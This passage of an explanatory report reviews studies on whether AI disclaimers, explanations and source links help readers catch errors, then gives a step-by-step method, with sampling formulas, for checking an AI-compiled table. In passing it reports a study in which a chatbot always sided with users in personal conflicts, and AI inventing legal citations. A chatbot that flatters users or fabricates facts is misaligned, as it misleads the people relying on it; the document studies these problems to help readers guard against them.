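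Confidence marks have the same problem because they also come from the model. They can help readers find errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Hover cards, sidebars and matched passages bring source text closer to the claim, which makes checking easier for readers willing to do it. But they still have to lead to the right passage, and the reader needs time to use it.

Even so, explanations can leave people with more correct answers overall. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, far more often than current search products are on simple factual questions. We can estimate the effect of a more accurate AI by assuming that people would respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

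| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Nothing | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as tested | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| 25% | 55.9% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

*Share of final answers that would be correct, calculated from the results of Kim and colleagues (2025).*

Links alone do best when the AI is wrong half the time. When it is wrong 10% of the time, explanations do better than links, because they mainly persuade people to accept answers, and most of the answers are right. Showing both does best, although people would still accept 77% of the wrong answers. That may be fine for trivia, but someone checking a drug dose needs to catch the rare error, and a display that raises average accuracy by encouraging agreement won't help with that. The estimate is rough, because people who get used to a reliable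 system may trust it more and check it less.

These experiments mostly used single questions with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. In the 2025 study, people who clicked on a source spent about a minute longer on the question. At that rate, checking a report with 300 claims would take an extra five hours, and few readers will do that no matter how the sources are displayed.

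## What do disclaimers change?

One-line warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" have had little measurable effect on whether people follow an AI's answer. Longer warnings lower trust in AI without clearly changing what people believe or do. In one experiment, a short reminder to verify helped people separate good advice from bad, but only on one of two tasks. Notes that describe a system's specific weaknesses are more promising, though the main test of them used a mock AI that labeled pictures and hotel reviews.

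### What the studies measured

In a June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are easy for companies to add but have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods compared. Of the 18 studies the review classifies, all examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined skepticism.

Ten of the studies measured only reliance. If a warning made no difference in one of them, it is unclear whether people missed the warning, ignored their doubts, or tried to check and failed. A bolder warning might help people who missed the first one, but not those who opened the source and couldn't find the relevant passage.

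The review is about chatbots that organizations offer to customers, patients and employees, but it found few direct studies of these chatbots. Most of its evidence comes from quizzes, prepared medical questions and similar tasks.

### One-line warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. Feedback attributed to ChatGPT then argued for the other diagnosis, and the student could switch. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

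The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Students in both groups seldom took the AI's advice, so the warning had little room to reduce reliance. The estimate is also so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds of a switch or more than doubled them. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the warning improved anyone's judgment.

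The warning may still have made students who kept their diagnosis more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among these students, 60% of those who saw the warning gave an explanation, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same warning on readers of a misleading article. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided case for "trickle-down economics", the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some of the 603 participants read this article, and a control group read an unrelated one. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated content.

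The article shifted readers' opinions by a similar amount whether it carried ChatGPT's name or a human author's. Adding ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article had no significant effect on trust or opinions. The researchers measured opinions on a contested theory, so the result may not apply to simple facts such as a date or a price.

*Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three experiments on how disclaimers affect people's perceptions of AI-generated scientific information and its authorship. The experiments help answer questions about credibility, but a reader can find a text less credible without spotting what is wrong with it.

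### Longer warnings

Spearing and colleagues also tried longer warnings, which explained that AI can reproduce human biases and invent facts. In a second experiment, with 620 people, the article included fabricated evidence, such as a nonexistent professor's finding that tax incentives had raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. Afterward, some readers saw a correction with a summary of the main criticisms of the theory and a note that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading.

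| What people read with the article | Trust in AI content | Agreement with the article's position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's one-line disclaimer | No significant change | No significant change |
| 174-word warning about AI | Lower | No significant change |
| 301-word warning about AI (second experiment) | Lower | No significant change |
| 77-word correction (second experiment) | No significant change | Lower |
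| 301-word warning and correction (second experiment) | Lower | Lower, and similar to people who never read the article |

The correction had a larger estimated effect on opinions than the 301-word warning, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Using both worked better than using either alone, and this was the clearest result. A company can print a general warning under every answer, but it can write a correction only after someone has checked the article and found the errors.

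*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on warnings about health information with 500 US adults. One group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a chat window. The other 384 first worked through cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad AI reply. Some got cards about AI in general, others got cards about health, and some also got cards explaining how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five prepared health conversations.

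People who had seen the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the group with the one-line warning. Researchers usually consider a gap of this size, 0.45 standard deviations, small to medium. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones did. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

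The results behind these averages varied with people's knowledge of AI, which the researchers measured with a two-question quiz. In the group with the one-line warning, the people who knew least trusted AI most and were most confident about when to use it. Among people who did well on the quiz, those who saw the cards were more confident than those who didn't. People who did badly lost more trust and gained no confidence.

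This part of the analysis was exploratory and involved 15 statistical tests. The link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a correction for that many tests, but the link between knowledge and trust (p = 0.033) would not.

Zhou and colleagues had hoped that the cards would raise confidence. But the people who knew least were the most confident, so losing some confidence might have helped them. The experiment can't settle this, because it measured how confident people felt and not whether they made good choices about when to use AI.

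The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the cards' content from the effect of the attention people paid to them. Participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card, rate its importance and write a short reflection on the set, while the other group could ignore its one line of text. And because every group saw some kind of warning, the study can't show what the standard disclaimer does by itself.

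The written reflections suggest one reason that lower trust didn't lead to clearer decisions. Many participants said they should be careful, and one wrote that "we can and should verify all important information before acting". But they rarely said what they would verify or how.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a study of flattery. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, but it didn't significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or whether they planned to make amends.

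That result doesn't prove that the specific warning had no influence. Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and their data can't rule out an effect that large on whether people thought they were in the right. Flattery about a personal conflict is also quite different from a wrong number in a table, which readers have no emotional reason to believe.

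### A disclaimer that helped

The best evidence for disclaimers comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and asked them to estimate the number of beans in each of two photographed jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem, because the AI might not know the full context.

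The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway toward the AI's number.

| Task | Disclaimer | Followed advice that would have helped | Followed advice that would not have helped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | No | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Logic | Yes | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Jars | No | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
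| Jars | Yes | 74% | 53% | 21 points |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, but on the jars they followed less of both. The researchers also tried highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the final answer, but neither significantly improved appropriate reliance in either task.

The improvement on the logic questions is modest evidence. Its p-value was 0.04, and the main analysis included 36 comparisons without correcting for their number, so we would expect one or two to look significant by chance. The task had only two questions, and the group with the disclaimer didn't get significantly more of them right than the group without it.

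The researchers had also asked participants not to use other sources, so the reminder can't have worked by getting people to check them. It may instead have made participants reread the argument. Rereading can expose a mistake in a logic problem, but it can't show whether a university requires a GPA of 3.0.

Bo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade as people get used to the message. Their participants saw it only four times, while someone who uses a chatbot every day may see it thousands of times.

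### Can a disclaimer make people overconfident?

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that a disclaimer can increase readers' trust in AI, because they may take an admission that it can be wrong as a sign of honesty. The idea is plausible, and one participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

The data in Todkar's study don't show that disclaimers cause overconfidence. The 52 participants, mostly young and highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings for short paragraphs on finance, health and AI. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, but Todkar doesn't report how trust differed between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, which is the comparison needed to support that claim. The study also didn't measure whether participants were right, so it can't show that they were more confident than they should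 have been.

Its measure of the disclaimers' influence is also a problem, because participants' ratings of how much the disclaimer had affected their opinion averaged 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer. Ratings with a disclaimer ranged from 3.23 to 3.40 depending on its position and style, and position made no significant difference. Todkar also sees signs that people ignored banners at the top of AI paragraphs, but the evidence is an average of 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer.

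Spearing and colleagues used a much larger sample to make the missing comparison and found no significant change in trust. A small increase for some readers remains possible.

### Why lower trust is not better judgment

Suppose an AI gives someone 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and they accept 90% of each kind. A general warning makes them more cautious, so they accept only 60% of each. With a note that points to the risky answers, they might accept 85% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

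| | No warning | General warning | Specific note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 48 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 56 | 82 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 20% | 20% | 8% |

The general warning prevents six mistakes, but it also leads the person to turn down 24 more right answers. The person accepts fewer answers, and those are just as unreliable as before. The jar results were close to this pattern, with the disclaimer reducing the use of good advice by six points and of bad advice by eight.

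A disclaimer can also make a reader's confidence less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and a warning lowers the reader's confidence in each answer from 90% to 60%. The reader was 10 points too confident before the warning and is 20 points underconfident after it. A warning that lowered their confidence to exactly 80% would make it right on average, but they still wouldn't know which 20 answers to doubt.

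A general warning can still be worthwhile when mistakes are dangerous. With these numbers, it does more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is over four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The warning also does less harm if people look up the answers they doubt instead of discarding them, but experiments on checking suggest that many people never look anything up.

### Naming the weak spots

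The note in that example is hypothetical, but Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested something similar in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people to sort real hotel reviews from fake ones, or to label satellite images or birds. Some people worked alone, and some had help from an AI described to them as 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and also saw a note whenever it was likely to fail, for example that it confused two kinds of image 80% of the time. The AI was a mock-up that got 19 of 20 ordinary items right but only 3 of 10 items in its two weak categories.

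In the study by Blanchard and colleagues, people who had AI with these notes were more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and birds, but not on the satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without notes. The study also didn't measure checking, because participants had no sources to consult. These results are narrower than the researchers' claim that the notes improved error checking and appropriate reliance in all three tasks.

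The notes helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers. People who had the AI without notes did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they accepted its wrong labels. With the notes, people did significantly better, because they could tell the birds apart themselves once they had a reason to look.

For the hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference in the categories where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it. Yet a review could only be real or fake, so when a note gave the AI's accuracy as 20%, people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer, but they didn't do this. An error rate may not be enough unless the note also explains what to do about it.

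The researchers think the notes also made people more willing to rely on the AI when no note appeared. That helped here, because the AI was right about 95% of those items. In a report whose author missed some weak spots, the same effect could lead readers to trust unflagged errors.

### Fewer medical disclaimers, and who is responsible for errors

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. These disclaimers appear within the answer itself, for example as a statement that the AI is not a doctor, and are separate from the fixed line that products such as ChatGPT show near the chat box.

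The experiments on general warnings suggest that removing a stock disclaimer may not change readers' behavior much. But a medical disclaimer applies to the subject of the question, and Zhou and colleagues found that health-specific warnings lowered trust more than general ones. The absence of a medical disclaimer also isn't a sign that an answer is safe, because 2025 models almost always left it out.

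Disclaimers also have a legal purpose, but they may give a company only limited protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure won't protect an organization. But as they describe it, the dispute was not about a warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so the case doesn't settle how much protection a prominent warning would give.

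People who pass on an AI's errors can be responsible for them too. Courts in several jurisdictions have penalized lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI invented, treating this as the lawyers' failure to check. A public database listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings worldwide by May 2026. General warnings evidently didn't prevent those cases, although the database can't show how many others they did prevent.

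### What a useful disclaimer would say

The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every cell of a table, so it doesn't help readers decide which cells to check first. A more useful note would list the fields most likely to be wrong, the date the system retrieved the pages, and what someone has checked. Here is how that might look for the table of civil engineering programs and their minimum GPAs.

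| Part of the note | Possible wording | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fields likely to fail | "The minimum GPA is the least reliable column, especially for Australian universities, which may use a different scale. Compare the number and its scale with the admissions page." | The reader knows where to start and what to compare |
| Date of retrieval | "The system downloaded these pages on November 28, 2026." | The reader knows that later changes are missing |
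| What someone checked | "A person compared 10 of the 16 GPAs with the universities' own pages. Nobody checked the other six, or looked for missing programs." | The reader can tell checked entries from unchecked ones |

The wording about likely failures applies the lesson of the woodpecker and hotel review examples by identifying where the system fails and what the reader can do about it. It works best beside the column or cell it describes, and Cabrera and colleagues showed their notes only with the items they applied to. They also recommend keeping notes short and limiting them to common or serious failures. A caution on every cell would be no more informative than a general warning.

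The date should be when the system downloaded the page, which may be earlier than when it wrote the report, since some search services return stored copies. If the copy's age is unknown, the note should list it as unknown.

A report that describes a number as "checked" also needs to explain what that means. It could mean that the link opened, that the page contained the number, or that someone confirmed the number with a second source. Without an explanation, readers may assume the last of these, which is the strongest. It is just as important for the report to list what nobody checked, because readers may otherwise assume that anything without a caution is reliable.

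None of these experiments tested a note like this on a table compiled from the web, so its benefit is still a reasonable guess. The benefit also depends on where the note's information comes from. The list of weak fields should come from errors that people have counted in earlier reports, and the statement about checking should come from a record of the checks. If the model writes "a person compared 10 of the 16 GPAs" only because such notes usually read that way, the reader has to verify the note too.

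## How should a reader check a machine-compiled report?

A reader with limited time should fully check the few claims that a decision depends on, then check a random sample of the rest. To check a claim, the reader opens the cited page, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim in detail. Finding entries that the report left out takes a separate search. Much of the evidence for this advice comes from studies of websites and news articles, so it supports the individual steps better than the whole procedure.

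An invented example shows how to use the steps together. A literacy charity in Kenya asks an AI agent for a table of foundations that fund education. The table lists 40 foundations and five facts about each: home city, whether it funds groups abroad, largest grant, next deadline and total giving last year. All 200 cells have links, and the charity's director has one hour to check them.

### Mark the claims the decision depends on

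The director plans to apply to four of the foundations. A wrong deadline or eligibility rule could waste weeks of work, while a wrong home city would do no harm. She marks 12 cells to check, three for each of the four foundations: whether it funds groups abroad, its largest grant and its deadline.

Readers usually check wrong answers no more often than right ones, so a reader should mark the claims to check before checking any. For the same reason, the harm an error would do is a better guide to which claims to mark than how doubtful they look.

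Readers can rarely check everything in a report. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked claims in an article about films and averaged six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. Some of those claims needed calculations, so a table cell with a good link might take only one minute to check, but 200 cells would still take three hours and 20 minutes.

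A reader of a prose report should first split long sentences into separate claims, as 15 of the 22 participants did. An AI system can help list the claims, but it may miss some. In the film study, AI picked out 88 claims and people added 73 by hand, though not all of those could be settled with data.

### Find the passage and compare it with the claim

A reader can check each claim by opening its link and using the browser's search function to find the relevant passage. Reading only the page's title isn't enough, because many cited pages are on the right topic but don't contain the claim.

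If a link is dead, a reader can look for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine. Link-checking software can't check every link for her. In one test by Rao and colleagues, 7–17% of links led to sites that blocked automated access, mostly academic publishers. A person can usually open those pages in a browser.

She then compares the passage with the claim on five points. According to the table, the Alder Trust (also invented) funds groups abroad and gives up to $50,000. The cited page reads: "In 2025 we offered up to £50,000 over two years to UK-registered charities working abroad."

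| Compare | In the table | On the page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Alder Trust | Alder Trust | Match |
| Number | 50,000 | 50,000 | Match |
| Unit | Dollars | Pounds, over two years | Wrong currency, and no mention of the period |
| Date | None given | 2025 | Possibly out of date |
| Scope | Groups abroad | UK-registered charities working abroad | The Kenyan charity can't apply |

A reader who searched the page for "50,000" and stopped there would have counted the cell as confirmed.

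Conclusions that go further than the data are easy to miss, even with the data at hand. One claim in the film article began with a correct statistic, that dramas had the highest average rating, but ended with the conclusion that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which doesn't follow. That claim accounted for most of the wrong verdicts on misleading claims in the study.

### Trace the fact to its primary source

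The cited page may have copied the fact from somewhere else, so a reader should look for the primary source. For a grant deadline, that would be the foundation's own application page, since a blog's list of deadlines could be a year old. For total giving, it would be the foundation's accounts. Checking the primary source catches errors that an AI system has copied accurately from a bad page. It also stops a reader from counting three websites as three confirmations when all of them copied the same blog.

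*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a course that teaches four fact-checking habits: finding the original, looking for trusted work on the subject, investigating the source, and starting again when a search is going nowhere.

An organization is usually the best source for its own deadlines, but not for whether it is independent. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute. Its website describes a nonprofit that works to improve health, but a few seconds of searching shows that giant food corporations back it.

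### Read laterally

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about it. The reader opens a new tab and searches for the name of the website or the organization behind it. Professional fact-checkers do this early, and they look through the search results before opening one. Historians and college students more often stay on the page and judge it by signs such as its design, its references or a ".org" address, which anyone can buy.

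The director does this for any unfamiliar website used as a source for one of her 12 cells. She also searches for the four foundations themselves, because a fake foundation could have a convincing website.

People can learn to read laterally, but they don't do it reliably. In the course that Brodsky and colleagues studied, 136 students had six class sessions on checking online information, while 94 had ordinary civics lessons from the same instructors. Afterward, the students judged four pieces of online content, such as a photograph and a fake news story. Depending on the type of content, 14–44% of the trained students read laterally and reached the right judgment, compared with 0–1% of the others. Before the course, students in both groups had said they did such checks between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% had successfully checked even one of the four pieces this way.

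*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 high school students who had six lessons with 228 who had none. The trained students improved significantly more. According to Andrews, they doubled their scores but still earned half the available points. A larger project gave 3,488 college students 150 minutes of online lessons, and their scores rose by 18%, according to DIG's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking*. The 18% compares scores at the start and end of the course, so other things the students learned could explain part of the rise.

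Other trials found little or no lasting benefit. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025) tested a fact-checking workshop in an experiment with 459 students. The workshop brought no significant improvement, and students didn't report using checking tools more often three months later. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomized trial with 2,666 German adults. Training in lateral reading and training in searching for specific claims both brought small improvements, some of which could be due to chance. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the control group.

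*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 studies of ways to teach people to assess sources. It reports effects as *g*, the difference between trained and untrained people's scores in standard deviations. The last column converts *g* into a more familiar measure, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Results combined | Average effect (*g*) | Untrained people whom the average trained person would outscore |
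|---|---|---|
| All teaching methods | 0.42 | 66% |
| Lateral reading | 0.55 | 71% |
| All methods, effect on how people search | 0.51 | 69% |
| All methods, effect on judgments of credibility | 0.29 | 61% |

Lateral reading had the largest average effect, but its lead over the other methods could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Results varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.34) to a very large positive one (1.44). The effect size (*g*) tended to rise by about 0.10 for every extra 100 minutes of training in lateral reading. Training changed how people searched more than it improved their judgments, so reading laterally doesn't guarantee the right conclusion.

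Still, outside sources seem to be a better guide than the look of a page. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* describes an experiment with 1,336 people. Those who learned to consult outside sources became better at telling true news from false, while those who learned to look for clues within the content, such as odd formatting, became more skeptical of both.

Searching can also mislead readers. In experiments described in Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, people encouraged to search online were about 20% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Searching for the claim's own words may bring up copies of the same story, so a neutral search is probably safer. The director would search for "Alder Trust eligibility" rather than "Alder Trust funds groups abroad".

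### Search for what is missing

To find foundations that the table left out, the director needs a second list, such as a directory of education funders. She picks ten foundations from it that meet her criteria, looks for them in the table, and finds seven.

If the table contains about 70% of the foundations that qualify, and all 40 of its rows belong there, then about 57 foundations qualify (40 / 0.7) and about 17 are missing. Both estimates are rough because they rely on a sample of only ten. They are also probably too low, because well-known foundations are likely to appear in both lists and obscure ones in neither.

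The reader should also search the source for any important fact marked "not found", since AI systems sometimes miss facts that are on the page. If she can't settle a claim, she should mark it as unresolved rather than correct.

### Spot-check the rest

The director has no time to check the other 36 foundations fully, but she has already relied on their rows in the table. If the table is wrong about whether a foundation funds groups abroad, she may have ruled out a good option. Checking a random sample of those rows gives her some idea of how common such errors are.

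If a share *e* of the cells is wrong, each randomly chosen cell has a probability of 1 − *e* of being right. The chance that a sample of *n* cells contains at least one error is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the cells are wrong, a random sample of 20 cells has a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), so more than a third of such samples would contain none.

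| Cells checked | 2% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| 30 | 45% | 79% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 70% | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes a very large table. In a table of 200 cells with ten errors, 20 checks would find at least one error 66% of the time, rather than the 64% the formula gives.

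The same formula shows what a clean sample means. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set the chance of seeing no errors to 5%:

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a reader checks 30 cells and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 10%, or 20 wrong cells in a table of 200. If the true rate were any higher, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of containing an error. To bring the limit down to 1%, the reader would need about 300 checks without an error, which is more than the table has cells.

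Both formulas hold only if the checker recognizes every error, but even specialists miss some. If the director notices only 70% of the errors she looks at, her chance of finding at least one in 20 checks falls from 64% to 51%, and the limit after 30 clean checks rises from about 10% to about 14%.

A reader should use a random number generator to choose which cells of a table to check. Checking the ones that look suspicious might find more errors, but it wouldn't show how common errors are in the rest of the table.

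She should also spread the sample across rows, because errors often share a cause. Suppose the agent confused two of the 36 foundations with others of the same name, and all ten cells in those rows are wrong. If she checks one cell in each of 20 rows, she has an 81% chance of finding an error, compared with 21% if she uses the same 20 checks on all five cells in four rows.

Sampling entries from different columns of a table helps the reader catch errors that affect a whole column, such as outdated deadlines. In a prose report, the sample should include claims from every section, because one poorly researched section may contain most of the errors.

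A small sample gives little information about any single column. With 20 checks, the director can look at four cells in each column. Even if all four are correct, more than half of that column could still be wrong. If she ruled out many foundations because of the column on funding abroad, she should take more of her sample from that column.

No sample of this kind can reveal omissions, however large it is, because the reader can draw it only from what the table contains.

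### Use the table, repair it or discard it

The director's hour looks like this:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Mark the 12 cells that matter | 6 minutes |
| Check them fully, at two minutes each | 24 minutes |
| Look for missing foundations | 10 minutes |
| Spot-check 20 other cells, at one minute each | 20 minutes |

At four minutes per check, as in the film study, the 12 important cells would take 48 minutes. In that case, she should skip the sample and treat the other 36 rows as unchecked.

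Before sampling, the reader decides what she will do with each result. The upper limits are calculated as they are for a clean sample.

| Errors in 20 cells | 95% upper limit for the error rate | What she will do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | Use the table, and check any cell that becomes important later |
| 1 | 22% | Correct the error and look for others with the same cause |
| 2 | 28% | Do the same, and stop using the affected column or source until she has checked it |
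| 3 or more | At least 34% | Discard the facts and keep only the names as a starting list |

The cutoff of three errors is a judgment that suits this decision. She would discard a table about 8% of the time if 5% of its cells were wrong, and about 79% of the time if 20% were. Many AI tables would fail. About 16% of the cells listed by SearchOS, one of the best systems in the 2026 table tests, were wrong, and a table with that error rate would fail about 64% of the time. She can stop checking at the third error, because the remaining checks can't change the outcome.

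How much checking a report needs depends on its use. Someone making a mailing list could tolerate more errors, but in a table of drug doses, a person should check every dose that anyone will use, not just a sample.

In the example, the full check finds two errors among the 12 important cells, both about the Alder Trust, so the director drops it. The spot check finds two wrong deadlines, both from a grants directory that still had last year's dates. Of the 40 deadlines, 15 link to that directory, so she deletes those 15. Three foundations remain on her shortlist with confirmed facts, and the independent list has given her three more to consider.

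### Starting with an AI verdict

A reader might save time by asking an AI system for a verdict first. In the film study, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues gave participants a browser extension that put checking tools beside the article. Participants could get an automatic verdict from GPT-4.1, question the model in a chat, search the data on 1,724 films or make their own charts.

Nine people mostly began with AI and then confirmed its answer by hand. Six began by hand and used AI as a supplement, and four used both side by side. Many changed their approach from one claim to the next, and one person gave up on automatic verdicts after the first was wrong. People opened the chart tool 55 times after the automatic check had finished, often to test its conclusion.

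The researchers included six claims with known answers. The table shows how often the automatic verdicts and the participants' final verdicts matched those answers.

| Type of claim | Verdicts | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

People with all these tools were right in only four more cases than the automatic check. Their average confidence was 6.35 out of 7, so they rarely seem to have realized they might be wrong. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the AI's verdicts helped or misled people. It also can't show which order of work is best.

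Most participants were experienced with charts and used AI almost every day, so other readers might find checking by hand harder. Participants who found the chart tool too difficult had to depend on AI tools they trusted less. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now, and a newer one might do better on misleading claims.

A cautious reader can have the AI find the passage or do the arithmetic, but reach their own verdict before reading the AI's. The director could ask the AI for the sentence on the Alder Trust's website about who can apply, open the page to confirm that the sentence is there, and decide for herself what it means.

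### When to run the request again

Running the same request again can reveal errors, because the system's answers sometimes vary from day to day. If two versions of a table have different values in the same cell, at least one is wrong, or they use different dates or definitions. Matching values are weaker evidence that the cell is right, because the system may have used the same bad page or misread the request in the same way both times.

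A second model can help for the same reason, and it has the same limit. Suppose 20 of the 200 cells are wrong. A second model fills in the table from scratch, repeats 12 of the errors, gets the other eight cells right and makes eight new mistakes elsewhere. The two tables differ in 16 cells. The director would find eight of the original errors by checking those cells, compared with one or two on average by checking 16 cells at random. But 12 errors would remain among the 184 cells on which the models agree.

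The reader should therefore not show the second model the first table, because the model might accept the entries without checking them. The second check will also be more useful if the model has to use different sources. Asking it to "find each deadline on the foundation's own website" could reveal that the dates from the grants directory are old, while asking it to "check this table" might lead it back to the same directory.

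Cells on which two models disagree are good places to look for errors, but checking them can't replace checking the random sample. They aren't typical of the table, so their error rate can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest of it.

### What a compiler can supply

Whoever compiles the report, whether a company or a colleague with an AI tool, can do much of this work in advance. The most useful addition is the exact passage behind each claim, with enough surrounding text to show its unit, date and scope. If this cut a spot check from 60 seconds to 20, the director could check 60 cells instead of 20 in her 20 minutes. If she found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would then be 5% instead of about 15%.

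Software should copy the passage directly from the saved page, because a model may misquote it. The compiler should also run a link checker, which takes little work to write. Rao and colleagues built one in only 83 lines.

Each passage also needs its retrieval date, and each gap needs an explanation. An empty deadline cell could mean that the foundation accepts applications all year, that its page wouldn't open, or that the agent never looked. The reader knows where to start if the cell reads "No deadline found on the application page, November 28," and she knows to try the page herself if it reads "page would not open."

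Finally, the compiler can report a sample check in enough detail for readers to use the formulas: "A person compared 30 of the 200 cells, chosen at random, with the foundations' own websites. Two were wrong, and we corrected them." If the 170 unchecked cells have the same error rate, about 11 of them are still wrong.
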